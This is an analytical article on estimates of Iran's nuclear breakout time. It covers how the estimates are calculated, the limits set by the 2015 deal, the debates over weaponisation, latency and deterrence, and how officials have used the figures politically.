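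One bomb would also be of limited use. A state that wanted to test its design would need material for at least two, which would double the estimate, according to Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015). A small arsenal would take several times as long. Thielmann's *Breaking Down Iran's Breakout Capacity* (2014) therefore proposed a second measure, "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible arsenal. The usual reason for counting only to the first bomb is that other governments will find a state's programme difficult to stop once it has one, as explained in *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?* by Amos Yadlin and Ephraim Asculai of INSS, an Israeli research institute.

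Breakout also has a legal sense. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, distinguishes the moment a state breaks out of its commitments under the NPT from the moment it has the material for a weapon and nobody can any longer stop it. The two need not coincide, since a state could give its three months' notice and leave the treaty with no weapons-grade uranium, or make highly enriched uranium under safeguards while still a party. Samore expected that Iran could one day claim to need such material for research reactors. Yadlin and Asculai doubt that a government rushing to build a bomb would bother with the notice period.

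### What an estimate depends on

Analysts first need to know how much uranium the state has already enriched, to what level, and in what chemical form. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so a modest amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent can shorten the estimated breakout time more than a large amount of reactor fuel. Uranium in solid form takes longer to use because the state must first turn it back into gas.

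Breakout estimates also depend on how well the centrifuges work. Iran's first model, the IR-1, has a long public record in IAEA reports, and the United States reportedly keeps a set of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Iran's newer models have no comparable record, and the Arms Control Association says this makes estimates less precise.

The remaining assumptions concern how a dash for material would go. Iran had arranged its machines to make low enriched uranium, and an analyst must guess how long it would take to rearrange them and how many would break in the process. The analyst must also guess whether and how quickly Iran would install more machines, and how much material it would lose. Crisis Group observes that analysts usually assume a dash free of the technical problems that had plagued the programme for a decade, which shortens their estimates. All such estimates also assume that the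 state would use facilities known to outsiders.

These assumptions divided even the governments negotiating with Iran, according to Crisis Group. In March 2015 Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated a breakout time of seven to eight months under the deal then described in the press, while American officials were promising a year. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen wrote that it was important to know what parameters Washington had used. The terms he examined were a little looser than the final ones, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that may not explain the whole gap. Part of the argument was about how much the IR-1 could produce. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends the administration's assumption of average performance by arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock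 quickly and had little reason to run its machines below their best.

### The estimates for Iran, 2013 to 2024

American officials gave most of the well-known estimates of breakout time. The White House's April 2015 fact sheet, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, estimates Iran's breakout time at that point and under the coming nuclear deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects later official statements, and Semafor's *Iran could be getting closer to building a nuclear weapon, US warns* (2024) reports one by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

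| Date or period | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| April 2015, during the negotiations | 2–3 months | The White House |
| Under the 2015 deal | At least 12 months | The White House |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service |
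| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Blinken, in Semafor |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted or converted its stock at that level, and the Arms Control Association says this increased the breakout time. Yet in April 2015 the White House estimated it at two to three months. Its fact sheet doesn't show the calculation, so a reader can't tell whether the change was too small to show in whole months or whether officials had altered an assumption.

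The later decline has a clearer cause. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. It accumulated more enriched uranium, installed better centrifuges, and in 2021 enriched first to 20 percent and then to 60 percent. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official, told a congressional committee that Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce a bomb's worth of material in 2018 and "now it would take about 12 days", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a local television station.

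*Blinken says Iran's nuclear weapon breakout time is probably down* (Hansler and Atwood, 2024) called one to two weeks the shortest breakout time American officials had ever mentioned. But the State Department had given a shorter estimate, one week, more than two years earlier. Such small differences mean little, since a few days' delay in rearranging the centrifuges would account for them.

State Department officials said that a return to the deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to the full 12 months, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* makes the same point about Iran's experience of enriching to 60 percent. Iran's engineers would keep what they had learned even if the country shipped uranium abroad or dismantled centrifuges.

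### Which limits produced the twelve months

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The parties settled the outline in Lausanne in April and completed the text in Vienna on 14 July.

Three of the agreement's limits lengthened the breakout time. The first limited Iran's centrifuges. Iran had about 19,000 installed and agreed to keep 6,104, of which only 5,060 would enrich uranium, all of them IR-1s. About 1,000 of the more efficient second-generation centrifuges would go into storage under IAEA monitoring. These terms were to last ten years.

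Iran also agreed to cut its stock of low enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, and to enrich no further than 3.67 percent, both for 15 years. The Belfer Center estimated that the smaller stock, even if enriched further, would supply about a fifth of the material for a bomb. Iran would therefore have to start almost from natural uranium, with less than a third of its centrifuges. Neither cut alone would have lengthened breakout time as much, because a large stock would have given even a small plant a head start, and 19,000 centrifuges could have made up for a small stock much sooner.

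US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said in a statement in The Iran Primer that scientists at the Department of Energy and its laboratories evaluated technical proposals throughout the nuclear talks with Iran. He gave a separate breakout time of several years for plutonium, because Iran had agreed to redesign its Arak reactor and send the used fuel abroad.

The deal's inspection terms affected how much of the breakout time would be left when other governments discovered an attempt, but did not lengthen that time. Inspectors were to have regular access to Iran's nuclear facilities, watch the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years, and monitor uranium mills for 25.

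Supporters of the deal were less consistent about how long the one-year breakout time would last. The White House promised at least ten years. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says more than a decade, because agreed limits on advanced machines would hold Iran's capacity steady in years 11 to 13. Samore expected breakout time to fall from year 11, and noted that the number of advanced machines Iran could install was not public. Some contributors to his guide thought it would be a few months by year 15, and others a few weeks. In an interview reported by BTPM (2015), a public broadcaster in New York State, President Obama said both that the deal bought "13, 14, 15 years" of a breakout time of at least a year, and that by years 13 to 15 breakout time might have "shrunk almost down to zero".

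### Why negotiators chose a year

The 12-month target for breakout time was not based on a technical finding. *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces its first prominent mention to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left as the Obama administration's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction and later edited the Belfer guide. Samore described a year's warning as a compromise the White House would accept, and said it would leave more than enough time to destroy the enrichment plant. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a minimum of one year "a very clear standard" for the talks. Early in 2015, British Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond called it the six powers' "key red line".

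Kerry spoke only of an opportunity to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, later explained that the year was meant to allow time "to generate an international response". Neither description specifies what the response would be, although the case for a year depends on what it is.

A one-year breakout time is more than enough for an air strike. Heeley and Gard (2014), in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone*, argued that the United States could react in weeks because plans were already drawn up. They opposed leaving Iran only a few weeks from a bomb's worth of material, but thought that insisting on a year might needlessly wreck the talks. Crisis Group saw little practical difference between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months, since American forces in the Persian Gulf could strike within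 days.

Sanctions would take much longer. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post opinion article reprinted by the Bahraini research centre Derasat, argues that American intelligence agencies would first spend months confirming a violation. The IAEA would then argue with Iran about access, perhaps for months more, and the Security Council would need further months to agree on a resolution. New sanctions could begin to hurt Iran's economy only after that. The article also points out that the United States has never used force over a violation of an arms-control agreement.

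Heinonen divided the year in a similar way, into the time needed to detect a violation and the time left to act on it. If Iran didn't try to hide the violation, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board to act one or two weeks after that. In a disputed case, confirmation alone could take three months or more.

Chin and Lincy concluded that a one-year standard must rely on the threat of force, because new sanctions could not take effect in time. They quote the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" that sanctions could change the decision of a leadership already openly breaking the agreement. This seems right when a country breaks out openly. A year gave diplomats time to try other responses first, but only military action could reliably work in that time.

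### The dispute over three months

In *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw* (Kuperman 2015), published in the New York Times on 23 June 2015, three weeks before the final deal, Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued that the promised one-year breakout time was an illusion. He estimated that Iran's breakout time was then a little under two months and would be about three months under the deal. By his estimates, the six powers would be lifting sanctions in return for roughly one extra month.

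Graham Allison and Samore replied on 2 July in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, and the centre published Kuperman's answer, *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, four days later. Kuperman accepted that the administration's assumptions, if correct, would give a breakout time of about a year. The two sides disagreed about what to assume for spare centrifuges, the remaining uranium and the amount needed for a bomb.

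Kuperman thought it "laughable" that Iran would race for a bomb with only the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed it to run, while it had thousands more in storage. Allison and Samore answered that Iran would first have to reassemble and repair the stored centrifuges, which would take weeks or even months, and that inspectors would catch it immediately. Kuperman replied that he had never claimed Iran could reinstall them at once, and that detection would not matter if Iran was racing for a bomb openly. He cited David Albright, a specialist on Iran's programme, who had told the Senate that Iran could reinstall about 1,000 of the better centrifuges within several months and cut its breakout time to well below a year.

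According to Brookings, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 the following year. Even at its fastest, then, it installed fewer in two years than the roughly 13,000 it would have in storage. Sanctions may have slowed Iran then, and stored machines would not have to be built, so reinstallation could be faster. The record makes a full reinstallation within a few months unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Albright's smaller number.

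Kuperman believed that Iran could keep large amounts of uranium in solid form and convert it back to gas within weeks. Allison and Samore said that Moniz had explicitly ruled this out, and that Iran would have to dilute the material or send it abroad. Kuperman wished they were right but said Iran had refused, insisting that it needed its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent for a research reactor. The final text mostly contradicted Kuperman, because its limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas "or the equivalent in other chemical forms" covered solid forms too.

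The last disagreement was about how much material a country needs for a bomb. The administration apparently defined breakout time as the time needed to produce one significant quantity, but Kuperman said that a bomb could be made with much less. Allison and Samore called the significant quantity the "agreed definition" of a bomb's worth and said that a country building its first bomb would need more material than an expert would. Their phrase is close to the misreading that George Moore later complained about. Brookings considered the smaller amount Kuperman's best argument, but doubted that a government risking breakout would gamble on a design that used less material.

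By Kuperman's own account, the assumption about how much material a bomb needs shortened the breakout estimate most, and the spare centrifuges, which his critics raised first, shortened it least. The assumption about material is also the hardest to check, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium but cannot find out how much material a government would consider enough for a bomb it has not designed.

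Allison and Samore asked what state would break out to get a single bomb. Kuperman replied that Obama, not he, had made that scenario the test of the deal. He worried that after three months the world "could not rule out" an Iranian weapon, which is close to the IAEA's reasoning in defining the significant quantity. He wanted to know the worst case, while the administration wanted a reasonable forecast. Three months looks too short as a forecast, because it needed all three of his assumptions to hold and the final deal largely removed one of them. But Albright's testimony suggests that 12 months was not a safe minimum either.

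### Estimates for the bomb itself

Governments have published fewer estimates for weaponisation, and these vary more. The table lists some of them beside material estimates from about the same time.

*Iran can enrich enough uranium for nuclear bomb within 4 months* (Shoval, 2021) reports Israeli military intelligence's annual assessment, which is the source for one row of the table.

| Date | Source | Enough material for one bomb | Weaponisation or complete bomb |
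|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal took effect | US estimates, in Congressional Research Service and The White House | 2–3 months | Weaponisation: 1 year |
| June 2020 | Israeli assessment, in Arms Control Association | 6 months | Complete bomb: about 2 years |
| February 2021 | Israeli military intelligence, in Shoval | 4 months | Complete bomb: within 2 years |
| March–April 2022 | State Department officials, in Congressional Research Service | As little as 1 week | Weaponisation: about 1 year |
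| July 2024 | Blinken, in Semafor | 1–2 weeks | Weapon: at least a year |

Some other estimates are shorter than these, and some are longer. Crisis Group expected weaponisation to take 6 to 18 months after the material was ready. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but didn't explain his assumptions.

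Adding the two columns together would often be a mistake. In 2015 American intelligence agencies assumed that Iran could produce the material and do the other work in parallel, so they estimated about a year for the whole project. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* gives about a year to a weapon before the deal, when the material alone would have taken two to three months. The deal lengthened the time needed for the material to a year, but if the other work was still done in parallel, the total would still have been about a year.

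The deal thus made breakout time at least four times longer without necessarily delaying a first bomb by much. Its benefit was to lengthen enrichment, which happens in large plants where inspectors can see it, whereas weaponisation is easier to hide and harder to measure. Iran could have left two months of enrichment until the end of the project, but it would have had to begin 12 months of enrichment at the start, in view of the inspectors.

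The Israeli estimate of two years puzzled people because by 2021 Iran had more uranium and better centrifuges than a few years earlier, yet seemed further from a bomb. Yadlin and Asculai explained that earlier estimates covered only the time needed to produce the material, while some newer ones added the time needed to build the weapon. They considered two years optimistic because it assumed that Iran had done no weapons work since 2003 and would start only after producing the uranium. Their own scenarios ran from about four months to two years, and they recommended planning for eight months to a year. The largest uncertainty was how long the weapons work would take and how much of it Iran could do while enriching.

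Even the wording of the 2020 assessment is uncertain, since both accounts of it rest on a leak. The Arms Control Association describes six months as the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. The Times of Israel's *Iran edging closer to nuclear bomb, Israeli defense officials assess* (2020), citing the Walla news site, describes it as the time to produce "all the components" of a bomb, with two years to assemble one. In the second account, Iran would be much closer to a bomb after six months. The association's account is more plausible, mainly because it fits other estimates from that period.

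Israeli officials also used different end points when they argued with one another. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli intel. community battle continues on Iran nuke threat* reports one assessment that a bomb would take Iran another two years. It contrasts this with statements by Benjamin Netanyahu and the leaders of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Iran was three to four months from having enough uranium for one. Both estimates could have been correct, because the first was the time to build a weapon and the second was the time to obtain the material for it.

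## Capability and intent: what the numbers leave out

A government can learn from a breakout estimate how soon another state could have the material for a bomb, but not whether that state wants one. The Arms Control Association describes breakout as a measure of "technical capacity and capability, not intent". It warns that relying too heavily on the estimates makes an Iranian bomb look inevitable, even though the decision to build one is political.

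Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, similarly finds that Americans in the Cold War argued about the balance of nuclear forces and the loopholes in arms-control treaties, and paid too little attention to the Soviet goals that determined whether either mattered.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whether or not it wants them. Brewer (2026) treats latency as a spectrum in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor is near the bottom, while one with large enrichment or reprocessing plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles is near the top.

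Hedging means deliberately keeping the option of a nuclear weapon open without building one. Brewer, who worked on Iran as an American intelligence analyst, quotes Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran's definition, "latency with intent". A hedging government hopes to gain some of the security of a nuclear power without the risks of a full weapons programme. Often its leaders don't agree on whether to build a bomb. A state can hedge even while giving up capability, as Iran arguably did under the 2015 deal.

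Specialists have no agreed definition of a threshold state. Brewer uses the term loosely, for a state with high latency that could quickly build a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defines a threshold state more exactly, as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Levite and Dalton look for progress in five areas: fissile material, weaponisation, delivery vehicles, the military organisation to operate the weapons, and a strategy for holding the option in reserve.

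| Condition | Intent | Time to a first device |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | No weapons purpose | More than 2 years |
| Hedging | To create an option it can reverse | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | To have an option it can use quickly | 3–6 months |

These times are how long it takes to reach a finished device, so they are not breakout times. In 2022 State Department officials estimated that Iran's breakout time was as little as a week but that weaponisation would take about a year. Those estimates put Iran outside the three-to-six-month zone, although Levite and Dalton treat Iran as the most prominent threshold case.

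The two studies also define their terms differently. Brewer uses "latency" for every state with the capacity, including hedgers, while Levite and Dalton reserve it for states that acquired the capacity without meaning to create a weapons option. For them, "threshold" implies deliberate pursuit. Others apply that label on technical grounds alone, as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio did when he said that enriching to 60 percent made a country "in essence" a threshold state. A reader who uses Levite and Dalton's definition will mistake his statement about enrichment for a claim about intent.

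### From a short breakout time to a threat

Set out in steps, the reasoning that critics object to is this:

1. The state could have enough material for a bomb within weeks.
2. A state that could have the material will go on to build a bomb, either now or when it suits it.
3. Therefore a short breakout time is itself the threat.

Analysts can argue about the first premise with centrifuge counts and stock figures. The second premise infers intent from capability. If it means that a state will build a bomb now, we can check it against the historical record. If it means that a state will build one when it suits it, it is almost impossible to refute, because one can say of any state without a bomb that the right moment hasn't come. This version also moves the argument to what would make a bomb worth having, and breakout time has no bearing on that.

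Japan is the usual counterexample to the prediction. It has separated plutonium from used reactor fuel since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. That timing matches a threshold state's on their scale, but they see little public evidence of any active plan. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) estimates that Japan has produced thousands of significant quantities. Hymans and Gratias attribute Japan's restraint largely to domestic politics, since its institutions would obstruct any quick decision by its leaders to make weapons. International safeguards are a further obstacle.

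Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enrichment plants and no weapons programmes. Brazil once went much further than the other two. According to Levite and Dalton, it prepared two shafts for nuclear tests but never carried out a test, and it ended the project in 1990. They count about thirty states that explored acquiring nuclear weapons or the capacity to make them between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of those that approached the threshold stopped short or turned back.

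A few countries that were able to build nuclear weapons eventually did. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't start manufacturing weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. In 1984 it was still an example of capability without an arsenal, but it remained one for only a few more years. Japan's restraint isn't guaranteed either. Its government is reviewing the three principles by which it has long renounced nuclear weapons. In South Korea, many politicians openly want their country to acquire nuclear latency because they doubt that the United States will keep protecting it.

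The record therefore refutes the prediction as a general rule, but it doesn't show how likely any particular state is to build a bomb. Judging that requires knowledge of the state's politics, enemies and allies.

### What American intelligence concluded about Iran

In December 2007 the US government published the main judgements of *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Council estimate that assessed capability and intent separately. The estimate opens with a high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. US intelligence agencies also assessed, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, but they did not know whether it currently intended to do so.

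They had much less doubt about what Iran could do. They were highly confident that it had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to. They thought it would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

In their previous assessment, from May 2005, the agencies had high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons", but thought it unlikely to have one before the early to mid-2010s. Two and a half years later, their judgement of Iran's intent had changed radically, while their forecast of when it could have a weapon was roughly the same.

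A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponisation and secret work on uranium. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. Iran was therefore improving its ability to make bomb material even though, as far as the agencies could tell, nobody there was working on a bomb.

Many readers missed the footnote. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study of the episode, describes how the estimate's first clause drew attention away from everything after it. The estimate seemed to undercut the Bush administration's campaign for sanctions against the enrichment that the footnote excluded. But the agencies had concluded that Iran stopped its weapons work mainly because of international pressure, which was an argument for more pressure. Treverton thinks the agencies should have covered the civil and military programmes together,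 or at least opened with a prominent warning about what they had left out.

Critics such as Phillips (2008) were harsher. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, he argued that publishing the estimate had set back American efforts to contain Iran. He also complained that the public summary contained none of the evidence for such a large reversal. That complaint was reasonable, because anyone can check a claim about Iran's centrifuges against the IAEA's published counts, but the public had to take the judgement about 2003 on trust.

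Treverton notes that senior intelligence officials nevertheless repeated the judgement's main findings many times up to early 2012. In January of that year James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon, partly by developing capabilities that would put it in a better position to do so. He did not know whether it would decide to build one. He also testified that Iran weighed costs and benefits, which gave other governments a chance to influence it. In February 2016, according to the Arms Control Association, Clapper said that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers" to a weapon but that he saw no sign it intended to pursue one.

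Crisis Group pointed out in March 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for the previous four years, yet Iran had not rushed to build a bomb and was negotiating a deal that would lengthen that time.

Something similar happened after the United States left that deal. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to three to six months. Yet the State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not carrying out key weapons work and had not decided to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association adds that Iran told the IAEA about each breach in advance and chose steps it could reverse, which is consistent with wanting sanctions relief. The association favoured a return to the deal, so it had a reason to interpret Iran's conduct charitably. The State Department's agreement on this point is more persuasive because it was part of the administration that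 had abandoned the deal.

### Where to draw the line

If a short breakout time doesn't make a state a nuclear power, a later step must, and Hymans and Gratias compare two candidates, possessing one significant quantity and conducting an explosive test. Leaders disagreed on where to draw the line in 2013. President Obama had threatened force to prevent an Iranian weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to prevent the capability to build one. Hymans and Gratias side with Obama and argue for the test.

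One argument for relying on nuclear tests is that they give outsiders hard data, whereas a secret stock of material leaves them guessing and allows a state to bluff. In the early 1990s American officials inferred from North Korea's plutonium that it already had one or two weapons. North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006, and that test fizzled. A government that wants to deter its enemies also has good reason to show them that its weapons work.

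The historical record mostly supports Hymans and Gratias. Of the ten states generally thought to have built nuclear weapons, they find only one, Israel, that almost certainly put them into service without a test. Other scholars would add South Africa and Pakistan, but Hymans and Gratias answer that South Africa probably carried out a secret test in 1979, and that Pakistan, by its former president's account, had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests.

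They doubt that Iran would copy Israel. Israel had strong institutions that could keep a secret, an American ally willing to look away, no nuclear-armed rival in its region, and excellent scientists with French help. Iran had none of these advantages, and it also tended to test its technology. By their count, Iran carried out 35 flight tests of its medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012, and they found that it tested more often as sanctions and threats of attack grew.

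The missile record is suggestive, but the comparison with nuclear tests is strained. A country can fire dozens of missiles and still have plenty, while a first nuclear test would use up much of a new stock of material and show everyone that the country had broken its promises. A practical objection is that a test, though good proof that a state has become a nuclear power, comes too late for anyone who hoped to stop it. Hymans and Gratias acknowledge that acquiring a significant quantity would be a major event, and they don't claim to settle how other governments should respond.

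### Why capability still matters

The American and Israeli officials who wanted an earlier line had a better argument than the three steps above. Hymans and Gratias report that these officials believed fissile material was the last stage at which outsiders could reliably follow Iran's progress. Once Iran had enough for a bomb, they argued, nobody could be sure what it had done with the material, and the rest of the world would have to treat Iran as a nuclear power whether it was one or not. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, asked how anyone could tell that a country at the threshold had not assembled a weapon, and said, "I don't actually know how you would verify that."

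This argument depends only on the claim that outsiders might not find out in time if a capable state built a bomb, not on the premise that it will build one. Levite and Dalton similarly explain the usual focus on one significant quantity. Fissile material is an unavoidable bottleneck, and it is easier to observe and count than the other parts of a weapons programme. The IAEA has a mandate to check it, while no international body has one for weaponisation or delivery vehicles.

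Inspectors can verify capability only where they have access. The National Intelligence Council judged in 2007 that if Iran made highly enriched uranium for a weapon, it would probably do so at secret plants. Breakout estimates leave such plants out. Even a state's leaders can be wrong about what it can do. Levite and Dalton mention Iraqi scientists who apparently promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible.

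Intent can also change much faster than capability, since a leader can change his mind in a day but building and mastering centrifuges takes years. The National Intelligence Council thought that only a political decision to abandon the goal of nuclear weapons would plausibly keep Iran from eventually producing them, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible".

Other governments may take a long time to notice the change. The history of the 2007 estimate shows this, though critics of breakout estimates often cite it for their side. Treverton reports that in a nearly final draft in June 2007, analysts still judged that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. They reviewed their work after receiving new intelligence, and the published version dated the halt to 2003. The analysts had taken almost four years to recognise that Iran had stopped, and they might have been as slow to recognise a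 restart.

Some capabilities are evidence of intent. Uranium enriched above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses, and Levite and Dalton find no plausible civil or commercial purpose for Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, which amounted to several significant quantities. The stock is strong evidence against a purely civil programme, but much weaker evidence of a decision to build a weapon, because a government might also have accumulated it to keep the option of a bomb or to trade for sanctions relief.

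These replies justify measuring and limiting capability, and they suggest a more modest use for breakout time, as an estimate of how long other governments would have to respond if they had misjudged a state's intent or if that intent suddenly changed. A short breakout time leaves little time to correct a misjudgment but doesn't make one more likely, and two states with the same breakout time can present very different risks.

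### Does latency deter?

Outsiders measure a state's capability, but the state may also try to use it, by hinting that it will build a bomb if others attack or press it too hard. Scholars disagree about whether this works, and Brewer divides them into two groups.

Matthew Fuhrmann is the leading optimist. He and Benjamin Tkach found evidence that states with latency are less likely to become targets in international disputes. In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann describes three ways in which latency might deter an attacker:

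- The state threatens to build nuclear weapons in response, which he calls deterrence by proliferation.
- It threatens to build them and then use them against the attacker.
- It leaves the attacker unsure whether it already has some.

He expects deterrence to work only if the state can produce fissile material, has a great deal at stake, and its programme is not unambiguously meant for weapons. The last condition makes intent part of the theory, because opponents gain nothing by holding back if they believe the state will build the bomb whatever they do. Michael Mazarr had argued in the 1990s that "virtual nuclear arsenals" could deter through the threat to arm.

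Tristan Volpe studies how states use latency for a different purpose, to force concessions from other states. He thinks this works best within a narrow range, around the point at which a state becomes able to produce fissile material. A state with less capability can't credibly threaten to build a bomb. If it has much more, other states won't believe its promise not to build one, so they won't make concessions in exchange. Volpe suggests that deterrence may have the same problem.

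Rupal Mehta and Rachel Elizabeth Whitlark conclude that nuclear latency brings greater risks, including pressure and coercion meant to stop the programme before it succeeds. Kenneth Waltz, well known for arguing that nuclear weapons could make the world more stable, did not extend that argument to weapons that nobody had built. He called these virtual arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent".

### Iran's experience from 2023 to 2025

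Brewer tests these theories on Iran from Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 to January 2025, and then considers what the case implies for the strikes of June 2025. He uses the actions and statements of Iranian officials, press reports, published American intelligence assessments, and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He infers from these whether Iran's leaders regarded their nuclear programme as an asset or a liability, and then asks whether the programme restrained their opponents. He concedes that the leaders' views are hard to infer from open sources, and that the leaders did not all think alike.

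In his account, they saw an asset until about the spring of 2024. In November 2023 the IAEA's board met without censuring Iran, and immediately afterwards Iran sped up its production of 60 percent enriched uranium. In January the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. The United States discouraged European governments from seeking a censure at the board's meetings in November and March because, Western diplomats said, it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear programme and escalate in the region.

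The threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead the country to revise its nuclear doctrine, clearly hinting that it might build weapons. Israel's retaliation was small, and Brewer thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

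From the summer of 2024 the programme looked more like a liability. Israel devastated Hezbollah, Iran's most capable ally, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missiles. These losses gave Iran more reason to threaten to build a bomb, but its officials did so less often than in the spring. Brewer infers that they had come to see such threats as an invitation to attack. They turned to diplomacy instead, while Iranian scientists quietly did research that would shorten the path to a weapon. By July 2024 American intelligence agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not undertaking the key weapons work, although they still saw no decision to build a bomb.

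Brewer concludes that "more nuclear capability correlated with less security". Iran's latency helped protect it from the United States for a time, though the United States already wanted to avoid a regional war. It never stopped Israel from retaliating against Iran for its allies' attacks. Israel didn't strike Iran's main nuclear sites in October 2024, but Brewer attributes this to American pressure, because Israel attacked them eight months later, when a different president was willing to allow it.

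Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions, so according to his theory it should have deterred an attack. The American and Israeli intelligence services agreed that its supreme leader had not ordered a bomb. But Brewer adds that Iran had come so close to one that the remaining ambiguity could seem "a distinction without a difference" to the people deciding whether to strike. A defender of Fuhrmann could reply that the third condition then no longer held. This would save the theory but make it harder to use, because a hedging government would have to know how its enemies judged its intentions.

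The study covers one country in unusual circumstances. Hamas's attack had made Israel more willing to take risks, Iran had lost its strongest ally and its air defences, and the United States had a new president. Brewer cites all of these factors, which together might have led to an attack on a less advanced programme too. The case is therefore good evidence that latency failed to protect Iran, but weaker evidence of how much latency contributed to the attack on Iran. It probably did contribute, since Brewer identifies the recent weapons-related research as a key factor in Israel's decision.

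Israel and the United States were weakening Iran partly because they feared its nuclear programme, but a weaker Iran had more reason to want the bomb. In early 2025 American intelligence agencies reported that the supreme leader faced growing pressure to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003, and that public talk of a bomb had emboldened its advocates in the government.

Other governments may draw different conclusions from Iran's experience. In Texas National Security Review's podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was fairly confident that no country would see Iran as a successful case of latent deterrence to copy. Levite and Dalton expect some to reconsider the consequences of approaching the threshold. They warn that others may decide Iran's mistake was stopping there, and that only the weapons themselves would be enough.

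## Political uses of breakout estimates

Breakout time is useful in politics because it reduces a complicated nuclear programme to a single figure in weeks or months. The Obama administration used Iran's breakout time to promote the 2015 deal, and opponents used it to attack the deal. Iran later shortened its breakout time to put pressure on the United States. In 2025 and 2026, American and Israeli leaders used breakout time or similar figures to justify going to war.

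### Kerry's promise

During the talks with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry repeatedly promised that a deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, predicted in early 2015 that this would be his main selling point with a sceptical Congress. Officials were saying little about the terms, and laypeople would find a limit on centrifuges hard to judge but could easily understand a longer breakout time.

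FPRI quotes Gary Samore, who had by then left the White House, as saying that a one-year breakout time was "what they need to have in order to sell the deal" to Congress and American allies. So the one-year figure had a domestic purpose as well as the diplomatic one officials gave for it.

FPRI also argued that the administration benefited from a common misconception that Iran was eight weeks from a weapon, because almost any deal looks good by comparison. Kerry's two-month estimate covered only the time needed to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. FPRI doesn't show that he encouraged the confusion, but people who made the mistake would have valued the extra ten months more highly.

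According to FPRI, Kerry stopped making the promise in public after negotiators missed a deadline in November 2014. The White House returned to it in April 2015 in its fact sheet on the outline deal.

### Too short a year, or the wrong clock

Some opponents replied that a one-year breakout time was too short. FPRI thought these critics had "unwittingly" helped the administration by accepting months as the right way to judge a deal. Under the heading "There is No Clock", its article attacked the measure itself.

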